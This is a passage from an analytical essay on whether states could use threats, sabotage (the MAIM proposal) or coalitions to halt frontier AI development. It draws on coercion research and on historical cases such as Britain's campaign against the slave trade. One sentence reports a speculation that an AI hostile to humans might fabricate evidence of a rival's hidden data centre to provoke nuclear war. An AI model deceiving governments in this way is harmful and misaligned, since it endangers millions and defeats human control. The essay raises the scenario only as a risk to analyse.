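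A dataset would then contain 30 threats, with a success rate of 30%. That rate understates the superpower's influence, because the superpower has stopped 59 of the 100 projects, most of them without making a threat. It also overstates how well threats would work against the 20 most stubborn governments, which the superpower did not threaten. If it had threatened them too and only one had yielded, the success rate would have been 20% (10 of 50).

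On AI, the United States and China probably belong among the 20. Each is rich, nuclear-armed and publicly committed to the technology, and neither has yet risked telling the other to stop. The recorded success rates therefore probably overstate the chance that an ultimatum between them would work. They may understate the effect of quiet pressure on smaller countries, which might abandon a frontier project before anyone threatened them in public.

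Researchers have tried to address the problem in several ways. Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether selection could explain their result and conclude that it does not. TIES includes sanctions that were threatened but never imposed, because sanctions may work best when the threat alone is enough. *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence*, which uses cases from 1895 to 1985, applies stricter criteria for what counts as a threat and adds compromise as an outcome between success and failure. A demand to halt AI could easily end in compromise, perhaps with shared safety tests, and a study that recorded only success or failure would miss what the country making the demand had gained.

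*The Cost-Capitulation Paradox* draws on more than 124,000 documents to list every military mobilization and verbal threat that American presidents have used to compel another state since 1970. Theorists had expected threats to work better if a president committed himself publicly, spent money on moving forces, had a reputation for firmness or gave the target assurances. The results cast doubt on all four ideas. Selection may be part of the reason, since presidents usually send an aircraft carrier only after words have failed, so the most expensive threats go to the most stubborn targets. The finding about assurances weakens the case for the usual advice on coercion, but it doesn't show that a target would obey if it expected an attack anyway.

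### An ultimatum to Washington

The LessWrong commenter imagined Xi demanding international negotiations and threatening nuclear war. The pseudonymous blogger titotal had already considered a similar case in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy* (2023). In that scenario, Xi threatens to bomb data centres in Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantles OpenAI and bans AI research within six months.

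titotal puts the chance that Washington would comply at less than 1%. The Americans would probably think Xi was bluffing. They would also expect that giving in would bring more ultimatums, from China and from any other country that had noticed the method worked. They might respond by speeding up AI research in the hope of a defence against nuclear missiles, and by moving their data centres to safer places. When the six months ran out, Xi would have to back down or start a war. The 1% is a guess, and it may be too confident, but the reasons for a very low figure are good ones.

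A simple calculation shows how much the target's suspicions matter. Let q be the chance, in the target's view, of an attack if it refuses, and a the chance of one even if it obeys. The target should give in if

(q − a) × C > V + H

where C is the harm from an attack, V is the value of the AI work and H is the cost of yielding, including lost standing and later demands. Take C as 100, V as 20 and H as 10, all invented. If a is zero, the target should yield once q is above 30%. If it sees a 20% chance of attack even after obeying, q has to be above 50%. If it also expects a string of new demands, so that H rises to 40, q has to be above 80%. The sender can make the same threat with the same weapons in all three cases and get different answers.

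Sechser argued in 2010 that powerful states are less effective at coercion than they seem, because they can easily make further demands, which gives their targets good reason to resist the first one. The problem would be acute for AI, because a government with the only remaining frontier laboratories would be in a far better position to make its next demand.

Xi could instead demand negotiations, which would be easier to agree to than closing an industry. There is a precedent from 1969, when the Soviet Union hinted after clashes on the Chinese border that it might attack China's nuclear sites. China had been refusing talks about the border but agreed to them that autumn, and they began on 20 October. Scholars disagree about how much the nuclear hints contributed, since the Soviet Union had also massed troops on the border. The two countries did not sign a treaty on the main disputed stretch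 until 1991.

Talks that lasted 22 years could still be useful in a border dispute if they prevented fighting, but they would not delay AI if the laboratories kept working throughout. Xi would have to demand a pause during the talks, which is the harder demand again.

### The argument from resolve

Some LessWrong users think this reasoning underestimates how far a government that truly fears ASI would go. In their view, a major state would ban AI at home, and give up the money and power it offers, only if it believed that ASI would kill everyone. It would then prefer even a nuclear war, which some people would probably survive, to letting a rival finish the work. Its rival could see this and would give way, so the war would never happen. They argue that a government unwilling to risk nuclear war would not have been worried enough to ban AI.

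In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann think coercive nuclear threats lack credibility partly because carrying them out would harm the challenger too much when its own survival is rarely at stake. That assumption would not hold if ASI would kill the challenger's whole population. The threat would then resemble a promise to use nuclear weapons against an invader, which most governments take seriously.

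*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies similar reasoning to a group of states. It argues that no government that understood the danger would want to build ASI. It says that if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all made clear that they would treat any attempt as a threat to their lives, even a leader who disagreed would probably not want to test them. Yudkowsky also had an alliance in mind when he wrote in *Time* that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. An alliance that includes both leading AI powers is much more frightening than either alone, and those powers have already agreed to stop, which is most of what a lone state would have to achieve.

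A lone state's ban on advanced AI would be weak evidence that it was willing to fight to stop development abroad. A country might ban advanced AI because it feared for jobs, because its voters were angry or because its leader put the risk of extinction at 10%. Such a leader might accept prison sentences for executives at home and still refuse to bomb another nuclear power. A foreign government could not tell from the ban alone whether the leader would use force.

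The sender also has trouble proving that its belief is sincere, because a competitor seeking an advantage would make the same demand. A government that asks its rival to stop while its own companies carry on looks as though it wants to win. A participant in the discussion *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness* argues that the United States should begin by setting up a national commission with the power to check AI systems and ban them if necessary. China might plausibly follow that example.

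A Chinese ban at home would be weaker evidence of sincerity than an American one, because China would be giving up second place for a chance to end the American lead. American officials could therefore suspect that China had adopted even a genuine ban for competitive advantage.

The target could also believe that the sender was sincere but mistaken. Governments trust their own experts more than a rival's, so an American president whose scientists dismissed the danger would think the sender was frightened over something that was not a real emergency. He might exploit that fear by agreeing to stop in exchange for concessions on other issues, then continuing in secret.

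Once the deadline passes, the sender must either attack, which may kill millions of people within hours, or back down and hope that ASI comes later than expected or turns out to be controllable. A leader who made the threat while sure that ASI would cause extinction may find backing down more attractive when it is time to order the attack. The target can anticipate this and defy the threat.

This reply is incomplete, because the same reasoning would make all nuclear deterrence fail. A president whose country has been invaded also does better, at the last moment, by surrendering than by starting a nuclear war. Schelling's answer was that a leader can put forces on alert, send ships or permit a small clash, and so create a danger that neither side fully controls, instead of threatening a deliberate catastrophe. He called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". It makes resolve more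 believable, because even a leader who would never order a nuclear war might stumble into one. For the same reason, two governments that each expect the other to back down could fight a war that neither wanted.

### Coercive cooperation

Coercive cooperation, a proposal that builds on the proposed mutual sabotage regime MAIM, is meant to avoid sudden ultimatums. France, Britain or any other willing state would announce in advance which AI developments it would regard as a threat to its security. One example might be AI systems that do a large part of AI research outside an international framework.

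If a country crossed the threshold, the announcing state would start with market restrictions, then escalate to cyberattacks and sabotage, with missile strikes on data centres as a last resort. Each step would give the target another chance to back down. The warning would apply to every country, including allies, and would come with an offer to join an international body that controlled most frontier compute. Much of the intended effect is on public opinion. The argument is that voters and analysts in the United States and China would hear the warnings and start to press their own governments for an agreement.

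Announcing thresholds early should make a threat easier to sustain, because a threat made before anyone crosses a line is deterrence. But it may already be too late to do this for a threshold set at AI doing "a large part" of AI research. Frontier models now write some of their developers' code, so this threshold could soon require companies to stop something they were already doing.

The proposal would also keep the thresholds somewhat ambiguous, so that the announcing state isn't forced to attack as soon as someone crosses one. This is sensible for that state but less helpful to a company that wants to know what it may build, and it encourages each developer to assume that the limit is just beyond its next model.

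A medium-sized country would have two advantages over a superpower. If Sechser is right that targets resist powerful states because they fear further demands, France could more easily persuade Washington that obeying would not lead to endless demands. France would also be harder to accuse of only wanting to win the AI race. But few Americans would believe that France would fire missiles at data centres in Texas. The United States is France's most powerful ally and could do enormous harm to the French economy without using force.

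The proposal's advocate replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response, so a limited attack on a nuclear power need not be suicidal. But Ukraine was already fighting an invasion and had little left to lose by striking back, whereas France would be starting a war while peaceful and prosperous. The lower steps, such as joint European restrictions on American AI services, are much more believable and might win some concessions on safety or transparency, but they would be very unlikely to win a halt. Even the advocate is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

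### Where AI differs from the recorded cases

The most hopeful difference is that the target might come to agree with the sender. In an ordinary territorial dispute, one side's gain is the other's loss, so evidence won't persuade a government that it benefits from losing territory. But if ASI is as dangerous as the sender thinks, the target also benefits from stopping. In the earlier calculation, a target persuaded that ASI was as likely to hurt it as to help it would set V at zero. If it also didn't fear attack after complying, it should yield once q was above 10%, instead of 30%.

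Persuasion may also make the threat unnecessary. titotal points out that a world alarmed enough to risk nuclear war over AI would have many better options, including vast spending on safety research and economic pressure on the few countries that refused to join. Threats are most useful against governments that are partly convinced, or whose leaders accept the danger but need an excuse to overrule their companies, and nobody knows how common such governments would be.

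Coercion is also harder because a challenger can't seize an algorithm the way it can occupy an island. One of the two conditions that Sechser and Fuhrmann associate with success, the ability to take the disputed item by force, is therefore almost always missing. AI development also belongs mainly to private companies, so a president who wanted to give in would still face all the difficulties of imposing a ban at home.

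False evidence could also be dangerous. titotal suggests that an AI system hostile to humans might try to start a nuclear war by convincing governments that a rival had a hidden data centre. Nobody has seen a system attempt this, but people can fabricate evidence too, and the rival would find it very hard to prove that the data centre did not exist.

Delay also helps the target more than it would in a border dispute, where the issue is usually the same a year later. An AI developer that stalls for a year has a better model, and if it reaches ASI and keeps control of it, the target may no longer fear the sender's threats. The target therefore gains by agreeing to talks and dragging them out. The sender has to set a short deadline, but sanctions usually need longer to hurt, and so does convincing a sceptical government that the danger is real.

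## Strategic models: deterring AI projects by threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival to stall on cooperating can threaten to sabotage the rival's AI project. Sabotage doesn't need the rival's consent, and a state can begin it quietly, long before it would risk an ultimatum. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the best-known version of this idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

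### Why rivals would sabotage each other

The argument starts with one state racing to build superintelligence. If that state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may develop weapons that cancel its rivals' nuclear deterrents, and the rivals would then survive only as long as it allowed them to. Rivals lose either way, so they have a reason to disable the project before it is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they also have the means, because a frontier project needs enormous data centres, and no one can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles.

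The three authors describe a series of increasingly severe actions. A state would first spy on the project, then try to covertly sabotage a training run. If that failed, it could move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then physical strikes on them, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

They also claim that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, and that it needs no treaty because states only have to recognize that they can wreck each other's projects. States could plausibly deter each other this way, but the claim poorly describes their behaviour so far. American companies have kept building larger models, and no government has openly threatened to attack their data centres. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), asks why threats and sabotage aren't already visible if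 the motive is so strong. Some may have stayed secret, but secret threats can deter only those who hear them.

Under MAIM, a project is in danger if any one capable rival finds it intolerable. This would appeal to a country acting alone, because it would need neither allies nor a majority. In principle, either China or Russia could block an American project by itself.

However, the resulting stand-off would fall short of a halt. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only "destabilizing" projects and to leave everyday AI services alone, so companies would keep developing AI up to the point where it became destabilizing. They expect the stand-off to postpone superintelligence while governments work out ways to inspect one another, and they say it should not last for decades. A state that wanted a lasting worldwide halt would have to maintain its threat for much longer, against every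 country that became capable of a destabilizing project.

Deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage would get harder with time. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that progress in chips and algorithms does not depend on any one large data centre, so sabotage can hardly stop it. Eventually a dangerous project may not need a site big enough for a rival to find. The paper concludes that deterrence could slow AI development but is unlikely to halt it permanently.

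### When a strike is worth its cost

For the threat to work, the state making it has to be able to see the project, and both sides need a fairly clear idea of where the line is. A strike must also set the project back, and the state must prefer striking to waiting. The last condition is the easiest to write down. Let p be the chance that the project ends in disaster for the threatening state, D the loss if it does, s the chance that a strike stops the project, and K the cost of striking, including retaliation. A strike pays only if

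s × p × D > K

The table uses invented figures, with D set at 100 throughout.

| State considering a strike | p | s | s × p × D | K | Does a strike pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 50% | 40% | 20 | 10 | Yes |
| Doubtful | 5% | 40% | 2 | 10 | No |
| Alarmed, but the project is well protected | 50% | 10% | 5 | 10 | No |
| Alarmed, but expects heavy retaliation | 50% | 40% | 20 | 30 | No |

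With s at 40% and K at 10, a strike breaks even when p is 25% (10 ÷ (0.4 × 100)). Suppose the alarmed state threatens a builder that puts p at 5%. Both governments can act sensibly on their own estimates and still badly misread each other. The builder uses its own estimate to judge what the alarmed state will do. It calculates that a strike would gain 2 and lose 10, so it decides the threat is a bluff and carries on. The alarmed state assumes the builder sees the same danger it does, concludes that the builder is knowingly risking everyone's lives, and strikes.

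The builder and its rival could misread each other even if their scientists agreed. Suppose both sides think the project has a 10% chance of escaping control and a separate 20% chance of giving the builder lasting dominance over everyone else. The rival counts both outcomes as disasters, so its p is 30%, which is above the break-even point for a strike. The builder counts only the first, so its p is 10%, far below that point. Its officials, sure of their own good intentions, may find it hard to believe that anyone would start a war over the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that MAIM can work only if the main governments already believe in it, and they borrow a warning from nuclear strategy that there is always someone who doesn't get the word.

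Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a state can make its view clear by escalating gradually. A limited cyberattack takes effort and carries risk, so it is better evidence of alarm than a speech. This helps if the target knows who attacked it and why. But they also argue that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a builder regardless of who is responsible. Both claims can be true of different attacks, but an anonymous attack is a poor way to send a message because the builder may blame a criminal, an insider or a software fault.

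### Retaliation, disbelief and resilience

Many critics expect K to be too high. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would therefore risk nuclear war even if it used a cyberattack instead of missiles, and its leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance. A country that fired missiles at a data centre would also look like the aggressor, because training a model is normal business today.

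Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is itself aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect opinion to change as officials understand the danger, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinion may well change, but K depends mostly on what the builder's government would do after an attack, and that government is the least likely to accept that its own project was an act of war.

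The chance of disaster, p, may also look too low to the people who would have to order a strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a race between the United States and China brings three dangers: that the other side wins, that the race causes a war, and that humans lose control of AI. They doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over something that looked harmless, and think most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they had concrete evidence. But they think a government might accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy's did over Cuba, if one side's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed.

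*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by Burdette and Demelash from the American research organization RAND, examines the variables that make such an attack more or less likely. Burdette and Demelash are among the writers who consider an attack least likely, while Hendrycks and his co-authors are among those who consider it most likely. The newsletter Import AI draws a dilemma from a later version of the study. Officials who learn how powerful AI might become can prepare for it, but they may also be more willing to attack. Advocates of a halt who succeed in alarming a government could therefore cause a war.

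Other proposals would lower D. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, proposes making the United States more resilient to the arrival of human-level AI, so that it doesn't need to race or cripple its rivals. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise prefers mutual restraint, assurances and resilience to threats of preventive war. A country that expects to survive its rival's breakthrough has less reason to strike, which makes the world more stable, but it also has less reason to stop anyone's AI development. Resilience also would not protect against a danger that would kill everyone.

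### Seeing the project in time

Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from permitted AI work to a dangerous system. The state threatening sabotage has to notice the project, decide what to do and act before that time runs out.

Hendrycks and colleagues draw their main line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Thousands of copies could work on the next generation at once. Even if they sped up research only tenfold, they would fit a decade of progress into a year. Abecassis objects that this line is drawn about as late as possible, because a recursion might be over before a foreign government recognized it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it lasts months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it.

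Months may not be enough for a government that wants to escalate gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that its spies need two months to confirm that a company has crossed the line and its leaders need one month to decide what to do. The government then spends a month on each of three steps of escalation to give the target a chance to back down. If breakout takes a year, these six months leave time to spare, but if it takes three months, the government has to skip the warnings or let the project finish. Gradual escalation makes a threat more believable and a war less likely, but it uses up the time in which a strike could still help.

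A builder can also approach the line in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible, because AI coding agents do so much of AI companies' engineering. No government has treated that as a reason for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja defend some vagueness about where the line is. They argue that the United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack must be to bring a nuclear response, yet no one has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But an attack on a power grid is a single hostile event that everyone would recognize, while AI companies release slightly better models every few weeks.

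Inspections would help, and MAIM's proponents hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to punish rivals for crossing it. The state could avoid this problem by making threats unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail and would give the target a reason to resist. Espionage is a less drastic option, at least for a state with good spies, and could reveal enough to support an early threat.

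Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large data centres. Satellites and trade records can reveal both, and neither is close to superintelligence, so breakout time would be longer. This line would also suit a government that wants a halt, because it would prevent advanced AI development instead of stopping it at the last moment. But the target would have to give up far more, including most of the benefits of better AI. The United States and China also crossed the line years ago, so a threat to enforce it now would be compellence, with the difficulties that brings.

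### How much sabotage would delay

Even a well-timed strike may not achieve much. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so an attacker who ruins a training run destroys only the work done since the last good copy. Abecassis also doubts that cyberattacks or missiles could reach enough of the hardware, because it is spread over many sites and belongs to different companies.

Two tabletop exercises on AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, offer a little evidence on this point. Players take the roles of governments and companies and respond to a developing crisis. According to Abecassis, the American and Chinese sides have often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept building at a slower pace. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. He admits that his sample is small, and the result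 depends heavily on what the organizers assume about sabotage. The exercises are better evidence of how people in the field expect governments to behave than of how much damage an attack would do.

Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage. They say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Such delays matter, but the attacker would have to keep causing them to maintain a halt. Suppose each strike delays the project by two years and the halt has to last for twenty. The attacker would need ten strikes. At the earlier loss of 10 per strike, it would lose 100 in total, as much as from the disaster itself, so the plan makes sense only if the target gives up after the first few strikes.

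It is doubtful that the target would give up. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the original proposal, that a country loses about as much by halting a project as by having it sabotaged. If the project is worth 20 and a strike has a 40% chance of stopping it, a country that goes ahead can expect 12 (20 × 0.6), and nothing if it stops. It should stop only if going ahead would cause other losses of more than 12, such as wasted money, expensive protection or damage outside the AI industry. Abecassis concludes that an effective threat would probably have to include damage outside the AI industry, which makes a wider war more likely.

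Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing ASI. If a state threatens to sabotage only the riskiest methods, builders have a reason to choose safer ones, and any builder that still uses the risky ones must divert money from research to protection. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to slow AI development, but it doesn't help a government that wants everyone to stop, because the threat works best when the target can comply and still get most of what it wants.

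### Projects that are hard to attack

A developer that expects sabotage can protect its data centres. Moving one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They want states to agree not to protect data centres this way, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit defences against ballistic missiles.

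Better computer security is much cheaper, and companies have other reasons to want it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that a government-backed frontier project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at the wrong building because its rival had begun to hide its work. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly address this by proposing that states build data centres far from cities and open them to inspection, but a state trying to build superintelligence in secret would do neither.

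Barnett and Scher point out that MAIM requires security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a dangerous model but weak enough to let rival governments watch the project and sabotage it. Some supporters of MAIM might therefore have to argue against the strongest protection for model weights. A president would find it very hard to tell voters that American laboratories should stay vulnerable to Chinese spies.

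Wildeford and Delaney also list seven features that make nuclear deterrence reliable, including a clear line, visible attacks, known attackers and weapons that survive a first strike, and argue that most of them are absent or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the comparison is unfair, because MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, while MAIM would stop a project before it became a danger. This answers some of the objections, since a state doesn't need to survive a first strike by ASI if it prevents ASI. But it makes the objections about visibility and a clear line more serious, because a state that acts in advance has to judge what a project will become.

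### The choice between racing and sabotage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to explain why states race. Each of two states gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, even though both would do better if neither raced. They argue that a lone winner is less likely to dominate the world than people think and that racing is more dangerous, so they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. A state that trusts its rival then no longer gains by racing. But racing is still never the worse choice, so a state that distrusts its rival would race. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters.

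Suppose the first version also allows sabotage, which succeeds with probability s. A successful attack leaves the lone racer with 0 and restores the balance, so the other state gets 3. Racing alone is then worth 4 × (1 − s), which is less than the 3 for restraint once s is above 25%. A state facing a racer gets 3 × s if it relies on sabotage and 2 if it races too, so it should prefer sabotage only if s is above 67%. Between 25% and 67%, the threat of sabotage would deter a rival who believed it, but the rival can work out that the state making the threat would rather race. Including the cost of an attack, which this calculation leaves out, would make sabotage even less attractive. The result may help to explain why players in the exercises raced and sabotaged each other at the same time.

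A government that regards ASI as certain death wouldn't get a payoff of 2 from joining the race, so it has more reason to rely on sabotage. It would also be better placed to bargain. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while speeding up its own, but would be readier to negotiate if China offered to slow down too. Halting at home would therefore make the threat less provocative, but it wouldn't settle how the United States could verify the halt.

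Delaney also gives rough odds for the main steps. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. The product is about 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But his second step already includes a six-month delay, so his figures imply at least a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) of that delay, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. All three figures are personal judgements, and a six-month delay is much less than a halt.

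Russia may be more likely than China to try. Delaney suggests that Russia has more reason to sabotage American AI because it can't hope to compete, and Hendrycks and Khoja think that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models. Russia's nuclear weapons would also make retaliation dangerous. But Russia would give up even less than China by demanding a halt, so Washington would have more reason to doubt its sincerity.

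### Middle powers against both superpowers

Most G20 countries are neither superpowers nor serious competitors in frontier AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers what would happen to them if states failed to agree on limits. It assumes that access to AI decides almost everything else. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems also improves them fastest, and its lead grows until no one can resist it. A middle power that can neither catch up nor restrain the leaders may have to ally itself with one of them and hope that the winner respects its independence. This is the paper's "Vassal's Wager", which the middle power loses if its patron breaks its word or loses control of the AI.

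The model depends heavily on the leader's advantage growing without limit. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from a superintelligence, and other researchers expect spies to keep stealing the leader's work. If they are right, a middle power has less to fear from an American or Chinese victory, though it would still have to fear a loss of control of AI.

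The same group has a plan to avoid the wager. Middle powers would form a coalition to prevent anyone from building ASI, without waiting for the United States or China to join. They would begin with economic pressure. If a superpower went ahead anyway, members would recognize a right to defend themselves against the attempt, backed by military deterrence. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to Conjecture and ControlAI and calls it admirably honest about what a halt would take, including threats to sabotage a former ally's critical digital infrastructure. He doesn't expect it to work, because he sees no way an American government would let another country dictate its AI policy.

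An online critic argued that if American or Chinese leaders believed ASI was two to five years away, they would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at decisive advantage. A co-author of the plan agreed that this was reasonable and said it was why the plan went beyond economic measures. He would be surprised if the coalition formed so quickly that it never needed the other measures. If ASI came soon, he hoped severe economic pressure would slow the superpowers long enough for the middle powers to take military deterrence seriously, but this relies on sanctions to gain time even though they act slowly.

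The critic also expected Washington to pressure members one at a time until some left. The author conceded that the first version of the plan hadn't dealt with this, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. He said the coalition would hold only if its leaders were deeply convinced that ASI threatened their countries' existence, either by killing everyone or by making one superpower permanently dominant. That is probably true, but it makes the plan depend on persuading perhaps a dozen governments before persuading the two that matter most. The penalties for leaving might also discourage countries from joining.

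A middle power acting alone looks very unlikely to meet the strike condition. Suppose France is as alarmed as the first state in the table, with p at 50% and D at 100, but has only a 10% chance of stopping an American project and would lose 30 from American retaliation. France would gain 5 from a strike and lose 30. If a coalition raised the chance of success to 40% and spread the retaliation so that France's share fell to 10, France would gain 20 and lose 10. These figures are invented, but they show why the plan needs many countries and why each might wait for the others to act, since a country that stayed out would get the same protection from ASI without any of the losses.

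Forethought, a research group, suggests a less confrontational strategy in which middle powers would avoid building their own frontier models and keep other kinds of leverage, such as factories, chip production and, for those that have them, nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike. They might also ask for American data centres to be located where they are easy to attack, as a guarantee that the United States would keep its promises. The strategy aims to share power after superintelligence arrives rather than to halt AI development.

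A middle power could start the coalition by itself. It could ban ASI at home, publish the terms on which it would act against a foreign project, and make those terms binding only after a set number of other countries signed. Until then, it would not have to carry out a threat that nobody believed. But the superpowers' projects would continue while it looked for signatures.

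## Case histories: states that acted alone to stop others

As far as anyone knows, no government has yet attacked an AI project to stop it, so the figures in the earlier strike calculations had to be invented. But states have often used force, alone or nearly alone, to stop other foreign activities. The useful facts about each case are what the state wanted to stop, what it did, how long the effect lasted, and what the state spent and lost.

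### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain came closer than any other state to ending a practice worldwide by itself. In 1807 Parliament banned the slave trade in British ships and colonies. This was a halt at home by the market leader, since British ships had carried 52% of the people whom slavers transported between 1791 and 1805. Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop everyone else, until Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. (Pape is the political scientist who re-examined the claimed successes of sanctions.)

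The British had expected other countries to follow their ban on the slave trade quickly, but their competitors took over the business. In the 35 years after the ban, sugar production in the British West Indies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. The slave trade also continued. Slavers had brought 771,000 Africans to the main importing countries in the 1790s, and they still shipped an average of 525,000 a decade between 1811 and 1850.

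Britain had by far the strongest navy in the world, but that was not enough to end the slave trade. International law protected merchant ships from foreign searches in peacetime, so a slaver could escape a British patrol by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to them. Britain needed a treaty with every maritime state. It wanted the right to search ships, joint courts to try the crews, and the power to condemn a ship obviously equipped for slaving even if it was empty. Most governments agreed in principle to end the trade but resisted terms that would have worked.

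Britain used bribes, diplomatic pressure and finally force to stop other countries' slave trading. In 1839 Parliament authorized the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and Portugal signed a satisfactory treaty three years later. Parliament authorized the same searches of Brazilian ships in 1845. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave in within three months. Its new law against the trade had a large effect almost at once, because Brazil was the biggest remaining buyer.

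These methods of stopping the slave trade did not work on strong states. Britain's attempts to check ships flying the American flag contributed to a war scare in 1841, and it gave up patrolling Cuban waters in 1858 after a harsh American reaction. France agreed to mutual searches in 1831, but French public anger forced Britain to suspend the agreement in 1845. France left the trade for good only after its 1848 revolution, when it freed the slaves in its colonies. The United States accepted searches in 1862, when Abraham Lincoln's government was fighting a civil war and wanted British goodwill.

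Historians disagree about how much the patrols themselves achieved. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes new archival work by economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who find that the patrols were at best modestly successful, although at their peak they used more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. The patrols freed about 150,000 people. The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships* puts the number at nearly 200,000, out of 3.2 million whom slavers took from West Africa between 1808 and 1863. Either figure is about one person in twenty. Kaufmann and Pape nonetheless credit direct British efforts with ending about 80% of the trade, because they include the pressure that made Brazil and Cuba close their markets. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the same campaign that governments should use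 force sparingly, though the alternatives are unlikely to be easy either.

About 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, mostly from disease, and the campaign cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. The same share of American output today would be roughly $550 billion a year. Patrols, courts and diplomacy cost about 0.05% of national income. Most of the rest came from lost trade and higher sugar prices. A country that banned frontier AI might likewise find that enforcing the ban abroad cost much less than giving up the industry at home.

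Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence mainly to domestic politics. The core of the antislavery movement was Protestant Dissenters, who belonged to churches outside the Church of England and feared that God would punish the country for slavery. After 1832 they made up about 21% of the electorate, more than the gap between the two main parties' vote shares, so governments found it safer to continue the campaign than to drop it. Opponents of superintelligence have wide support in polls, but nobody has shown that a fifth of voters would put the issue first for thirty years.

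A campaign against ASI would have much less room for failure than the navy's campaign against slave ships. Each ship that got past the navy carried hundreds of people into slavery, but the navy could still try to stop the next one. If a single developer builds an ASI that escapes control, stopping the next developer may not help.

### One reactor in Iraq and one in Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, wanted to stop Saddam Hussein from using it to make plutonium for nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Iranian aircraft had bombed the reactor the previous September and done little damage. The Israeli raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The United Nations Security Council condemned it unanimously, and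 the United States briefly held back some fighter aircraft, but Israel faced no harsher penalty.

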